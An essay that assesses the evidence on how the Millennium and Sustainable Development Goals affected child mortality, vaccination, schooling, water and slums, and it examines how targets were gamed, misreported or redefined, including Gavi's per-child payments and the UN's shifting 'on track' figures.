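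Nearly every government adopted the goals at once, so researchers have no comparison group of countries without them. Many other things changed at about the same time. Friedman found that aid began to rise faster around 1999. African economies grew by 5.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2007. In *How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa*, Easterly (2009) describes this as the continent's fastest growth over any seven-year period. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria made its first grants in 2003, the year the United States launched its own large AIDS programme.

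But the goals may have worked through some of these factors. If a target persuades donors to pay for vaccines, a researcher who subtracts the effect of aid also subtracts part of the effect of the target.

Malaria is probably the clearest case. In 2005 the UN Millennium Project recommended handing out insecticide-treated bed nets on a mass scale, and the United States launched a malaria programme the same year. Malaria deaths fell by 2.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2005 and by 5.6 percent a year from 2005 to 2013. The nets are easy to link to the target. McArthur discloses that he managed the Millennium Project, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but he and Rasmussen say plainly that they did not test whether the goals caused anything.

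Even within one country, the causes are hard to separate. Zambia expanded malaria control at the same time as a new childhood vaccine, exclusive breastfeeding and services to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. *Assessing the Contribution of Malaria Vector Control* reports correlations of 0.77 to 0.90 between malaria control and the other programmes, too high to isolate the effect of malaria control.

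Cha (2017), in *The impact of the worldwide Millennium Development Goals campaign*, nevertheless credits the goals with all of the difference between the earlier trend and the actual result. By that measure, the goals account for 57 percent of the fall in Africa's child death rate between 2000 and 2011, though Cha's main estimates of impact are not statistically significant.

This can go badly wrong, as it does for Botswana, where maternal deaths rose from 140 to 350 per 100,000 births during the 1990s. Cha extends that rise to 867 in 2010 and credits the goals with the difference between that and the actual figure of 160. Much of the rise was probably due to AIDS, and there is little reason to think it would have continued at the same pace for another ten years. Even if it had, AIDS treatment would deserve much of the credit for reversing it.

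### Whether the target was unfair to Africa

In 2007 the United Nations reported that sub-Saharan Africa was "not on track to achieve any of the Goals", and many other organisations said the same. The economist William Easterly thinks the way officials designed the targets made several African successes look like failures.

Easterly's main example is poverty. Suppose Latin America cuts its poverty rate from 10 to 5 percent and Africa cuts its from 50 to 35 percent. Africa has lifted three times as large a share of its people out of poverty, but only Latin America has halved its rate. Economic growth also cuts poverty by a smaller percentage where most people are poor, since many of them are too far below the poverty line for a small rise in income to lift them over it. In his simulation, growth of 1 percent cuts the poverty rate by about 0.5 percent in the poorest countries and by 4 percent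 in the richest.

African countries therefore needed extraordinary economic growth to meet the target. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund calculated that 17 of them would need income per person to grow by 6 percent a year for a decade. Fewer than one in twenty of the country-decades between 1965 and 2005 had seen growth that fast. Clemens, Kenny and Moss (2004), in *The Trouble with the MDGs*, had already warned that many of the goals required progress at or beyond the limits of historical experience.

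Cha's figures show the same pattern for child deaths. Between 1990 and 2010, the African countries in the sample cut their death rate by an average of 52 per 1,000 births, which took them 45 percent of the way to the target. The Latin American and Caribbean countries cut theirs by 35 and got 83 percent of the way.

But percentages are a fair way to measure falling death rates, for the reason McArthur and Rasmussen give, and African countries did well by that measure after the goals were set. Their child death rates fell by 4.0 percent a year after 2000, compared with 2.9 percent in Latin America. Had that pace held for the full 25 years, the average African country would have cut its rate by 64 percent, close to the target. It missed the target mainly because its rate fell more slowly in the 1990s.

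Easterly objected to that as well. At a debate in Washington, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Are the Millennium Development Goals Unfair to Africa?* (2008), he asked why a campaign that began in 2000 should measure progress from 1990, when the 1990s had been a bad decade for Africa. Yet the 1990 baseline made the target easier even for Africa. Cutting child deaths by two thirds between 2000 and 2015 would have required a fall of 7.1 percent a year. With the 1990 baseline, the average African country needed a fall of 6.3 percent a year from 2000, and the average Latin American country needed 4.7 percent. This makes comparisons between regions unfair, but a 2000 baseline with the same two-thirds cut would have left Africa even further from the target.

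A better defence of the goals is that governments set the targets for the world as a whole and set no separate targets for regions. Later progress reports graded each region as if it had its own. Easterly accepts that the goals brought Africa attention and money, and that the gloomy reports were meant to do so. He replies that good intentions don't excuse an inaccurate measure of performance, which seems right.

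Some of the grades were based on very little data. In NYU DRI's *Was Africa set up to fail on the Millennium Development Goals?* (2010), Easterly says there were no 1990 figures for maternal deaths or AIDS, so nobody could know Africa's progress on either. Ghana had figures for child deaths, but they were unreliable. *Achieving MDG 4 in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that a monitoring group rated the country "No Progress" in 2008, based on an estimate that the death rate had fallen only from 120 to 115 since 1990. Two surveys from 2007 and 2008 suggested the country had done much better.

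### Meeting the target and speeding up

Cha compares Egypt with Senegal to show that meeting a target is different from speeding up progress. Egypt's child death rate fell from 86 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 44 in 2000 and 21 in 2011. This was far ahead of schedule, but continuing its 1990s trend would also have brought the rate to 21. Senegal's rate barely moved in the 1990s, from 136 to 130, and then halved to 65 by 2011. It was still behind the schedule, which required 54 by then, but its 1990s trend would have left it at 124.

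Ethiopia met the target and sped up its progress. Its child mortality rate fell from 205 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1990 to 64 in 2013, according to *How Ethiopia achieved Millennium Development Goal 4 through multisectoral interventions*. McArthur and Rasmussen estimate that almost 700,000 more Ethiopian children survived than the late-1990s trend implied. But only 12 of the 48 African countries in their data met the target.

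The evidence therefore supports the view that child deaths began to fall faster in most of the poorest countries, although most African countries missed the target. The goals plausibly helped to sustain this acceleration, especially through money for health programmes, but they can't have started it if it began in 1997.

The evidence that the date itself mattered is weaker still. If it did, we might expect governments to have tried harder as 2015 approached. Neither of the two main studies can show whether they did, because Friedman's data stop in 2010 and McArthur and Rasmussen average over the whole period up to 2015. An earlier deadline may have had this effect. The 1990 children's summit set goals for 2000, and child deaths in the poorest countries began to fall faster about three years before that date. This could have been a late push, but it could just as easily have been a recovery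 from the slump in progress after the Cold War ended.

AIDS treatment had a much closer deadline. In 2005 governments promised treatment by 2010 for everyone who needed it, which at the time meant about 6 million people. Doctors then began to recommend starting treatment earlier, so more people qualified, and in 2011 the UN set a new target of 15 million people by 2015. This changed both the date and the definition of the target, but made it harder to meet. Well over 15 million people were receiving treatment by 2015, but the number had been rising steeply before 2011, so the new date may have made little difference.

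## Vaccination, schooling, water and slum targets

Far fewer young children died in 2015 than in 1990, whatever caused the fall. For some other targets, the reported figure improved much more than the outcome people cared about. Governments claimed payment for almost twice as many newly vaccinated children as household surveys found, and schools reported a surge in pupils that parents did not report. UN agencies declared the safe water target met although hardly anyone had tested the water, and governments beat their slum target while the number of people living in slums rose.

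### How people game a target

Much of the vocabulary for gaming targets comes from studies of Soviet factories. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) applies it to the English health service. From 2001 the government published star ratings for health organisations. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, and managers with poor results were more likely to lose their jobs.

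A threshold effect occurs when people aim only to meet a target. English ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and tended to meet this target without exceeding it. Critics alleged that some services had moved depots from the countryside into towns so that crews could reach more patients in time, while rural patients waited longer. An AI company has a similar reason to settle for a benchmark score just inside its own limit.

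A ratchet effect occurs when officials base next year's target on this year's result. A Soviet factory director who beat the plan by 25 percent could expect a much harder plan the following year, so a sensible director would beat it by only 5 percent. Managers may also try to persuade officials to set an easy target at the start.

Output distortion means neglecting whatever nobody measures. One English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* reports that the economist Graham Cookson later found a similar trade-off in English hospitals, where waiting times fell but readmission rates worsened. Bevan and Hood also count false reporting as output distortion. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors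 found that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes.

The targets may still have done a lot of good. By March 2003 hardly any patients on English waiting lists had officially waited more than a year for hospital admission, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. But nobody systematically audited the English data, so Bevan and Hood can't tell how much of the improvement was genuine.

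They explain gaming partly by Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated when writing about British attempts to control inflation through the money supply. It holds that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for ...". The law concerns a relationship between two things, such as the money supply and inflation, that held while nobody was using one to control the other. The relationship breaks down because people change their behaviour once they know how officials will use the data. Goodhart's original is narrower than the version people often quote, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

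Bevan and Hood give the example of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients. A statistician with his practice's death records could have identified him in 1988, because Shipman didn't know anyone would use the records that way. If he had known how many deaths would trigger an investigation, he would probably have stayed below that number.

Goodhart's law doesn't cover every bad indicator. If an indicator was only loosely related to the outcome before it became a target, there was no regularity for the target to destroy.

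### Paying for each vaccinated child

Gavi is an international alliance that helps poor countries pay for vaccines. In 2000 it began giving governments $20 for every child, above a baseline number, who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3). Governments could spend the money as they liked, according to the development magazine D+C. *The World of Immunization* explains that health agencies often use DTP3 to judge a whole immunisation programme because every country is advised to give the vaccine and three doses are easy to compare across countries and years.

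Gavi calculated the payments from governments' own reports. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation* (Lim et al., 2008) compared those reports with household surveys. Up to 2006, the 51 countries in the scheme reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children. The survey-based estimate was 7.4 million, with a plausible range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, but payments based on the survey estimate would have totalled about $150 million.

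The exaggeration varied widely. According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), six countries overstated their increase about fourfold, ten overstated it more than twofold, 23 overstated it by less, and eight understated it. The remaining four are probably Armenia, Somalia, Zimbabwe and Myanmar, which vaccinated no additional children, according to CTV News' *Dozens of nations exaggerate vaccine figures*. In Mali and Niger, official coverage was almost 100 percent, but coverage measured by surveys was closer to 50 percent.

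Gavi paid for the increase in coverage rather than the level, which also made small reporting errors expensive. Suppose a country with a million infants a year raises its coverage from 70 to 75 percent. It has vaccinated 50,000 more children and should receive $1 million. If it reports 80 percent instead, it overstates its coverage by only one fifteenth but receives $2 million.

Lim and colleagues found that the gap between official and survey figures widened when countries joined the scheme, even after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them. Lim said the team didn't know exactly why the gap was so large, but he suggested that clinics kept poor records or that health workers felt pressure to meet their supervisors' targets.

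Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, ran a sharper test in *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (2014). They compared DTP3 with the measles vaccine, for which this scheme paid nothing. If poor record-keeping was the whole problem, the gap between official figures and surveys should have grown by about the same amount for both vaccines. In 91 surveys from 41 African countries, it grew more for DTP3 after 2000, as it would if the payments mattered. In the Center's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, they estimate that the payments led countries to overstate DTP3 coverage by only about 5 percent. That is far too little to explain the figures from Mali and Niger, so much of the exaggeration there must have had other causes.

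Later evidence makes the payments look even less important. Across 71 more recent surveys, official figures overstated coverage of other vaccines about as much as they overstated DTP3. The effect of the payments may have faded or may never have been very large.

The surveys also have problems. Gavi replied that survey estimates tend to be lower, possibly because they depend on mothers remembering which vaccines their children had and when. The Center for Global Development's *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008) notes that mothers' answers were only about 70 percent consistent from one survey to another, and that greed among officials doesn't explain why eight countries under-reported. Surveys can also disagree widely. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists two surveys used to estimate Pakistan's coverage in 2012, one giving 65 percent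 and the other 81 percent.

Gavi used government reports because it needed figures quickly to reward performance, and because it wanted to strengthen governments' record-keeping instead of building a parallel system. Record-keeping may have improved somewhat, since *Performance Based Reward for Immunization* reports that audits in nine countries showed better reporting under the scheme. Gavi pointed out that nobody had found any misuse of the money, but it suspended the payments while experts reviewed them.

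The scheme therefore seems to have caused some false reporting, though perhaps not much deliberate fraud. It may also have done good, since 7.4 million additional vaccinated children is a large number, even if only about half of what governments claimed. Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon (2019), in *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?*, find that Gavi's support as a whole raised vaccination rates and reduced child deaths. But they measured vaccination with WHO and UNICEF estimates, which rely partly on the same official reports.

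### Counting pupils

Many African countries abolished school fees to get more children into primary school, one of the Millennium aims. Parents had paid fees directly to the school, but now the central government paid a grant for each pupil. In the Center for Global Development's *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (2013), Sandefur explains that a head teacher who reported more pupils would get more teachers and funding. Parents answering a household survey had no such reason to exaggerate.

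Sandefur and Glassman compared the two sources in 46 surveys from 21 African countries, before and after the change in funding. Some of the differences are striking:

| Country and period | Fees abolished | Change in official enrolment rate (points) | Change in surveys (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 1998–2003 | 2003 | +17.8 | −3.6 |
| Rwanda, 2005–2010 | 2003 | +16.9 | +1.9 |
| Ethiopia, 2000–2005 | 2002 | +21.6 | +12.0 |
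| Tanzania, 1999–2004 | 2001 | +36.9 | +38.1 |

Across all the African countries, the gap between official and survey figures averaged 2.4 percentage points before governments abolished school fees and grew by roughly 10 points afterwards. Outside Africa, official figures rose slightly more slowly than survey figures, so official exaggeration isn't universal. Tanzania's very large increase was also apparently real.

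Kenya's official enrolment rate rose from 56 percent in 1998 to 74 percent in 2003, while the rate in the survey fell from 82 to 79 percent. The official level had therefore become more accurate, even though the reported surge was false. Schools may have left pupils off their returns when those pupils brought in no government money, and started counting them when they did. That would be much less dishonest than inventing pupils, but someone relying on the official trend would still conclude that free schooling had greatly increased enrolment.

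Both the vaccine payments and the school grants encouraged false reporting. Sandefur and Glassman argue that governments misled donors about vaccination, whereas head teachers misled governments about enrolment. An education minister could therefore have announced the reported enrolment gains in good faith.

The false trend hid the effect of free schooling on enrolment, which Kenyan officials needed to know. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues find in *Why Did Abolishing Fees Not Increase Public School Enrollment in Kenya?* that free schooling did not raise public enrolment rates but led to a large shift towards private schools. Poorer children entered the public schools, and some better-off families left, partly in response. In an earlier version of the study, Kimenyi, Mwabu and Sandefur (2011) report a modest rise in enrolment among less-educated households. They conclude that the government would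 have to improve teaching to raise enrolment as well as test scores.

Even an accurate register shows only that a child has a place at school, not whether the child can read. A government that cares only about enrolment can fill classrooms faster than it trains teachers, which would be output distortion in Bevan and Hood's sense.

### Misreporting and weak statistics

Deliberate misreporting is hard to prove, but it should leave a different pattern of errors from weak statistics. If people are responding to a reward, errors should grow when the reward begins, favour whoever receives it, and be largest in the figures that earn it. If the statistics are weak, errors should also appear before the reward and in figures that earn nothing, and some should go against the person reporting. The enrolment data fit the first pattern fairly well. The vaccination data fit both, since the gap widened after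 payments began, but measles figures, which earned nothing, were also wrong, and eight countries made errors that went against their own interest.

Weak statistics were common. The Center for Global Development's *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that only one country in the region had data on each of 12 Millennium Development Goal indicators between 1990 and 2009. The UN's database had figures on maternal deaths for 79 percent of developing countries, but only 11 percent had figures from any source other than international agencies' estimates. As with the hunger statistics, a change of method could therefore alter a country's record when nothing in the country had changed. Only 12 of the African Union's 54 members had a statistics office considered autonomous, so in most countries the people producing the figures worked under a ministry.

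These weaknesses also make cheating easier, because nobody has a reliable figure to compare with the false one. Household surveys help, but they can't replace official records. Kenya's education ministry has to decide which of about 20,000 schools need teachers and textbooks, and it can't work that out from a national survey with a small sample. Sandefur and Glassman suggest designing surveys to check the official records, with larger samples linked to visits to schools and clinics. Bevan and Hood similarly recommend auditing the data behind targets and adding random inspections that managers can't prepare for.

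### Safe water and the type of source

In the water target, governments promised to halve the proportion of people without sustainable access to "safe drinking water". The World Health Organization and UNICEF monitored progress by measuring how many people used an "improved source". *Global assessment of exposure to faecal contamination through drinking water* lists improved sources as piped water, public taps, boreholes, protected wells and springs, and collected rainwater. Open wells, rivers, water from carts and bottled water did not count. In 2012 the two agencies reported that the world had met the target five years early.

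The type of source is a proxy, something people measure because what they care about is harder to measure. A borehole is usually cleaner than a pond, but sewage can seep into a borehole, and water can become contaminated in the pipes. *Fecal Contamination of Drinking-Water in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Bain, Cronk and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had tested the water. Improved sources gave some protection, but many people using them could not count on water free of faecal contamination.

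Onda, LoBuglio and Bartram (2012), in *Global Access to Safe Water*, estimated how much difference this made. They took the only nationally representative test results then available, from a WHO and UNICEF project, and built a model that used other facts about each country to predict how much of its piped and other improved water was contaminated. They concluded that 1.8 billion people, 28 percent of the world, were using unsafe water. If that share was half the 1990 level, 56 percent of people were using unsafe water in 1990, which seems unlikely. The estimate is rough because it extends a small set of tests to most of the world, but the target probably hadn't been met in the sense an ordinary reader would understand it.

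The monitors could count boreholes perfectly and still be wrong about whether the water was safe, so this isn't a case of misreporting. It isn't a good example of Goodhart's law either, because a borehole next to a latrine would have been unsafe without any target. Goodhart's law would apply if governments had responded to the target by drilling cheap, badly protected boreholes, so that improved sources became less safe than before. That would also have been output distortion, but contamination found in a single round of tests doesn't show that it happened.

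The monitors had strong reasons to ask families where they got their water rather than test it. Asking costs very little, while testing requires equipment and trained staff in every country. The monitors also needed to compare the latest figures with 1990, and nobody could test the water that people had drunk then. Even in 2012 they had only one set of nationally representative tests, so without the survey question there would probably have been no global water indicator at all. Bartram, Brocklehurst and colleagues (2014), in *Global Monitoring of Water Supply and Sanitation*, argue that international monitoring helped bring about progress that reduced disease, although several of them worked for WHO or UNICEF and so had an interest in that conclusion.

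None of this justified announcing that the world had met a target for safe water. The monitors could have announced that the proportion of people without an improved source had halved, which was true and still good news. The target may have contributed little even to that, since McArthur and Rasmussen found that fewer people gained access than the earlier trend implied. The Sustainable Development Goals use a stricter definition for safely managed water. *Microbiological contamination of improved water sources, Mozambique* explains that the water must also be free of faecal bacteria, arsenic and fluoride contamination.

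### A slum target that was too easy

Governments promised to improve the lives of 100 million slum dwellers by 2020, a figure they took from an initiative called "Cities Without Slums". Nobody had yet properly counted how many people lived in slums. UN-Habitat, the UN agency responsible for the target, later produced the first baseline from more than a million household records. Its *Slums of the World* estimated that a third of the world's urban population lived in slums.

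According to later UN-Habitat figures reported by Energy Daily, 776.7 million people lived in slums in 2000. The target covered only 13 percent of them and allowed twenty years. By 2010, some 227 million people had moved out of slum conditions, according to UN News' *Over 200 million escape slums but overall number still rising* (2010). UN-Habitat's *Making Slums History* (2012) announced that governments had beaten the target by a factor of 2.2.

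Over the same ten years, the number of slum dwellers rose to 827.6 million. If both figures are right, about 278 million other people must have been born in slums or moved into them. To keep the total from rising, governments would have had to get that many people out in ten years, nearly three times what they had promised to do in twenty.

The number of people helped is a much weaker measure than the number still in need. The slum target used the first measure, so people who moved into slums did not count against it, as newly hungry people did against the Rome pledge. It also made no distinction between countries. China and India accounted for much of the improvement, and poorer countries did less well without affecting whether the target was judged to have been met.

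The slum target most resembles what Bevan and Hood describe as easy targets that managers negotiate to protect themselves, though governments may have set it low out of ignorance rather than by design. It also created the conditions for a threshold effect, because governments had passed it by 2010 and it required no further progress for the next ten years. The Taipei Times (2010) reports that UN-Habitat's director, Anna Tibaijuka, called beating the target "totally inadequate", as her agency forecast that 889 million people would be living in slums by 2020 unless governments took drastic action.

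## The Sustainable Development Goals due in 2020 and 2030

Only one Millennium target, the one on slums, had a 2020 deadline. In the Sustainable Development Goals, governments set that deadline for 21 targets, while most of the others are due in 2030. Governments had fully achieved none of the 21 by July 2021, according to the United Nations' *Looking at the 2020 Targets* (2021), a background note for a meeting that month.

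Governments had already set many of these dates in separate negotiations on biodiversity, chemicals and climate change, and copied them into the new goals. When the dates passed, the bodies running those negotiations could agree on new targets, but nobody had the job of deciding what to do with the copies in the goals. Dodds, Bartram and Ocampo (2017) anticipated this problem in *What should we do with the SDG Targets that fall in 2020?*, where they found no consistent procedure for continuing, changing, dropping or replacing an expired target. For several targets, including those on scholarships and youth unemployment, their table of plans lists only "nothing planned".

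The verdict that governments achieved none of the 21 targets is hard to check because many of the targets have no number. For example, governments promised to "substantially expand" scholarships for students from developing countries. The United Nations' *Progress summary for SDG targets with a 2020 deadline* (2021) reports that aid for scholarships rose from $1.3 billion in 2017 to $1.7 billion in 2019, which some people would call substantial. Ninety-eight percent of countries had passed laws on invasive species, but the species were spreading as fast as ever. A government could still claim success by pointing only to its laws, which are an output.

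The little evidence on whether the date itself changed behaviour is mixed. Some governments had planned to designate new marine reserves in 2020, the year of the deadline, which suggests they were working towards it. But on land, progress slowed as the deadline approached. The protected share of the most important wildlife sites had risen by 13 or 14 percentage points since 2000, but hardly at all in the last five years.

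### What happened to the expired targets

Twelve of the 21 targets overlap with the Aichi targets, which governments set in 2010 under the Convention on Biological Diversity. The convention's own published review, *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020), found that the world had fully met none of the 20 Aichi targets and had partly met six. In December 2022 the parties to the convention agreed to replace them with the Kunming-Montreal framework, which has 23 targets due in 2030.

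Some of the new targets are much harder. Governments had ten years to meet their promise to conserve 10 percent of coastal and marine areas by 2020, and they reached 7.74 percent. They then gave themselves eight years to reach 30 percent by 2030, though there may be good ecological reasons for the higher figure. The Sustainable Development Goals still have the old target of 10 percent by 2020. In mid-2021, after that deadline had passed, the United Nations wrote that the target "may still be met" because the pandemic had delayed some of the planned reserves, in effect extending the deadline without saying so.

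The road safety target was to halve the number of deaths and injuries by 2020. Its indicator is the death rate per 100,000 people, which leaves out injuries and adjusts for population growth. The rate fell about 8 percent, from 18.1 in 2010 to 16.7 in 2019. But the world's population grew from about 7.0 to 7.7 billion over those years, so on these figures the number of deaths rose slightly, from about 1.27 million to 1.29 million.

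In August 2020, four months before the 2020 deadline, the UN General Assembly declared a second "decade of action" on road safety and set a target of halving deaths and injuries between 2021 and 2030. This moved both the deadline and the baseline. Since the number of deaths had barely changed, the new target allows roughly as many deaths in 2030 as the old one allowed in 2020.

The climate finance target came from a promise rich countries made in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. In June 2021, after the deadline, governments were still negotiating how to track progress. That November, at the Glasgow climate summit, they noted "with deep regret" that rich countries had not yet met the goal. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include most of the donors, put the 2020 total at $83 billion and found that it first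 passed $100 billion in 2022. Governments had already agreed in Paris in 2015 to continue the $100 billion goal through 2025, and in Baku in 2024 they set a new one of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. As with biodiversity, the parties to a separate treaty admitted the failure and chose the new date.

Other targets have stayed in place after their deadlines. One was to double the least developed countries' share of world exports by 2020. Their share of trade in goods was still about 1 percent in 2019, half of what the target required. The United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that governments have not yet met the target. Nobody has retired it, whereas Anthropic retired some of the dated safety goals in its 2026 roadmap after their dates had passed.

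In their 2021 note, UN officials asked what would be "the best way to update the targets" and suggested that the General Assembly could order regular reviews. Leaving an expired target in place keeps the original promise available to read, but readers have to find out for themselves that the deadline has passed and that a different target may now apply.

### Indicators for targets already agreed

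Statisticians had little say in how governments worded the 169 targets. In 2013 they recommended that targets have numbers and dates where possible, and they offered 29 briefing notes during the negotiations, but governments mostly consulted them late or at short notice. In March 2015 the UN Statistical Commission set up a group of national statisticians, the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs), to work out how to measure whatever targets the governments agreed on.

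The group had about nine months to produce a full list of indicators. It received more than 12,000 comments from over 400 organisations, and it soon gave up on finding a single indicator for each target because many targets covered several subjects. One target was to increase the number of cities with plans for inclusion, efficient use of resources, climate change and disasters, but its two indicators measure only disaster strategies. The group couldn't reword the target because governments had insisted that their political compromise stay intact.

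Politics also affected the choice of indicators. The IAEG-SDGs' *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026) reports that some governments instructed their statisticians to oppose sensitive indicators. Some international agencies lobbied national ministries for indicators whose methods the group doubted.

Many of the indicators on the first list were not ready to use, so the statisticians sorted them into three tiers:

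| Tier | Meaning | Indicators at adoption | Indicators in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Agreed method, and at least half of countries regularly produce data | 83 | 165 |
| II | Agreed method, but countries don't regularly produce data | 59 | 61 |
| III | No agreed method | 83 | 0 |
| Mixed | Parts of the indicator fall in different tiers | 5 | 8 |

At first, more than a third of the indicators were in Tier III, which meant governments had promised a result without knowing how to measure it. By 2020 Tier III was empty, an achievement for five years' work. But an agreed method doesn't guarantee good data, and the statisticians concede that many of the more complex indicators still have gaps or rely on proxies.

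The group could make small refinements each year and larger ones in 2020 and 2025. In the 2020 review it made 36 major changes, which replaced, revised, added or deleted indicators. The rules for 2025 were stricter. The list had to stay about the same size, new indicators needed an agreed method and enough data, and the group would consider changes only in exceptional cases. The number of different indicators has hardly changed. It was 232 before the first review and 231 after it, and is now 234.

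These rules sensibly protect against the sort of late change that damaged confidence in the hunger figures. But they also meant that the statisticians could use the reviews to replace a bad indicator, not to change a vague target or an expired date. In 2020, when 21 targets were falling due, they revised the indicators and left every deadline unchanged.

The statisticians concluded in March 2026 that a gap between political ambition and technical feasibility had often produced targets that were "not clearly defined or easily measurable". Only about 30 percent of the targets, or about 50, state a quantity to reach, a much smaller share than in the Millennium Development Goals. For the next set of goals, they recommend fewer targets with clear numbers, and a formal role for statisticians during the negotiations between governments.

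Many of these experts helped to build the system they were judging, and they recommend keeping most of it and giving their profession more influence. Their criticism of the targets is still convincing, because anyone can confirm it by reading the list. It may be a little unfair to the negotiators, though, who probably had to accept some vague wording to get almost 200 governments to agree.

### How many targets are "on track"

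Each year the United Nations publishes a headline figure for progress towards 2030. *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2024* (2024) reported that "only 17 per cent" of the targets were on track. The figure in *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2025* (2025) was 35 percent, and in 2026 it was 36 percent. Someone who saw only these figures would think that progress had doubled between 2024 and 2025.

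It had not. The 2024 figure covers targets that are on track. The later figures cover targets that are on track *or making moderate progress*. The United Nations' *Unlocking the power of data for sustainable development* (2024) gives the full breakdown for 2024, so we can put all three years on the same basis:

| Year of report | Targets assessed | On track or moderate progress | Marginal progress or stagnation | Regression |
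|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 135 | 35% | 48% | 17% |
| 2025 | 137 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| 2026 | 139 | 36% | 49% | 15% |

The apparent jump from 17 to 35 percent comes entirely from a change in wording. In 2024 the United Nations grouped moderate progress with marginal progress, as "moderate to severe deviations from the desired trajectory". In 2025 it included moderate progress in the favourable headline figure. Without that category, the share of targets on track fell from 17 percent in 2024 to 15 percent in 2026, or from about 23 targets to 21.

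There is no evidence that officials did this to mislead anyone. They state the wider category in the headline, and the 2026 report includes the 15 percent figure. But the figure isn't in the report's foreword or list of key messages, which are what most journalists and ministers will read.

Targets rated as making "moderate progress" can also be on course to fall well short. According to the United Nations' *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2026), statisticians project the trend since 2015 forward to 2030 and compare the result with the change that governments promised. A target is on track if the trend would deliver at least 95 percent of that change, and progress is moderate if it would deliver between 50 and 95 percent.

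Suppose governments promise to halve a disease rate from 100 in 2015 to 50 in 2030, and the rate is 81 in 2024. If it keeps falling by the same percentage each year, it will be about 70 in 2030. That is a fall of about 30 points instead of the promised 50, and the grade is "moderate progress".

For measures without a numerical target, the statisticians had to set their own standard. They count an improvement of 2 percent a year as on track, whatever the subject. Over 15 years, that compounds to a rise of about 35 percent, or a fall of about 26 percent where lower is better. This solution is practical, but it left statisticians to define "substantially" after governments had declined to.

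They then average the scores of all the measures under a target, so a very good result can cancel out a bad one. They also apply the 2030 question to targets that expired in 2020. Governments had promised to maintain the genetic diversity of crops and livestock by 2020, and the formula graded that target "on track". The responsible agency objected that the world was "still far from" maintaining this diversity, and the statisticians lowered the grade by one step, to moderate progress. A target that governments missed in 2020 therefore still counts toward the 36 percent in 2026.

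Small changes from year to year mean very little, because the measures change too. The United Nations' *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2025) shows that statisticians judged the target on government spending for essential services by spending on health and social protection in the 2025 assessment. In 2026 they judged it by spending on education. The denominator also changes, and it excludes targets without enough data, of which there were 30 in 2026. The targets on track make up 12 percent of all 169, though some of the 30 excluded might be doing well.

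Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues (2026), in *The SDG Index and Dashboards*, find that 16.5 percent of targets are on track, close to the UN's figure of 15 percent. They work for the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, which does research separately from the UN's statisticians but under the auspices of the Secretary-General. Their figure has barely changed since 2024, when NDTV (2024) reported it as 16 percent.

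The agreement between the two estimates is reassuring but partly a coincidence. Fuller and colleagues choose their own indicators and seem to count each one, such as mobile broadband subscriptions, as a target. Where governments set no number, the team takes one from sources such as scientific studies or the average of the best-performing countries. Still, two groups using different methods concluded that the world is on course to meet roughly one target in six, so "over a third" is a poor summary.

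### Political effects of the goals

The broadest study of the goals' political effects is *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022), in which Biermann and colleagues analysed more than 3,000 scientific studies published between 2016 and April 2021. They looked for effects on how people talk about sustainable development, on laws and policies, and on institutions, including government spending.

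Biermann and colleagues found that governments, cities and companies had adopted the language of the goals, but new legislation and shifts in spending were rare. They conclude that the goals had only a limited effect on politics.

That conclusion may understate the goals' effects, because the evidence stops about a third of the way to 2030 and laws and budgets take longer to change than speeches. But the effects that were found may be overstated, since a government can attach the goals to a policy it had already planned. A review of existing studies can't show what would have happened without the goals.

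Later evidence mostly fits their view. More than 170 of the 193 UN members backed resolutions mentioning sustainable development in 2025, according to IISD's *SDSN Report Confirms Strong Global Commitment to SDGs Despite Headwinds* (2026), but voting for a resolution requires very little of a country. Official development aid fell by 23 percent that year, the largest annual drop on record, to about its level when the goals began. The goals may have encouraged some aid in the years between, but they evidently couldn't stop donors who wanted to cut it.

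The UN's statisticians are more positive. They think political commitment has been "powerful", especially where governments wrote the goals into national plans, and that countries' voluntary progress reviews got statisticians and policymakers talking to each other. They know the system well, but cause and effect are hard to separate, since a government that puts the goals in its national plan probably cared about them already.

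The clearest change is in measurement. The UN's database covered 115 indicators in 2016 and 233 in 2026, and the share of those with good country coverage rose from about a third to almost 70 percent. Donors gave $1.14 billion for statistics in developing countries in 2023, 57 percent more than in 2015, but the statisticians complain that most of the money they expected never arrived. By one early estimate, producing the measurable indicators in low- and middle-income countries would cost almost $3 billion a year.

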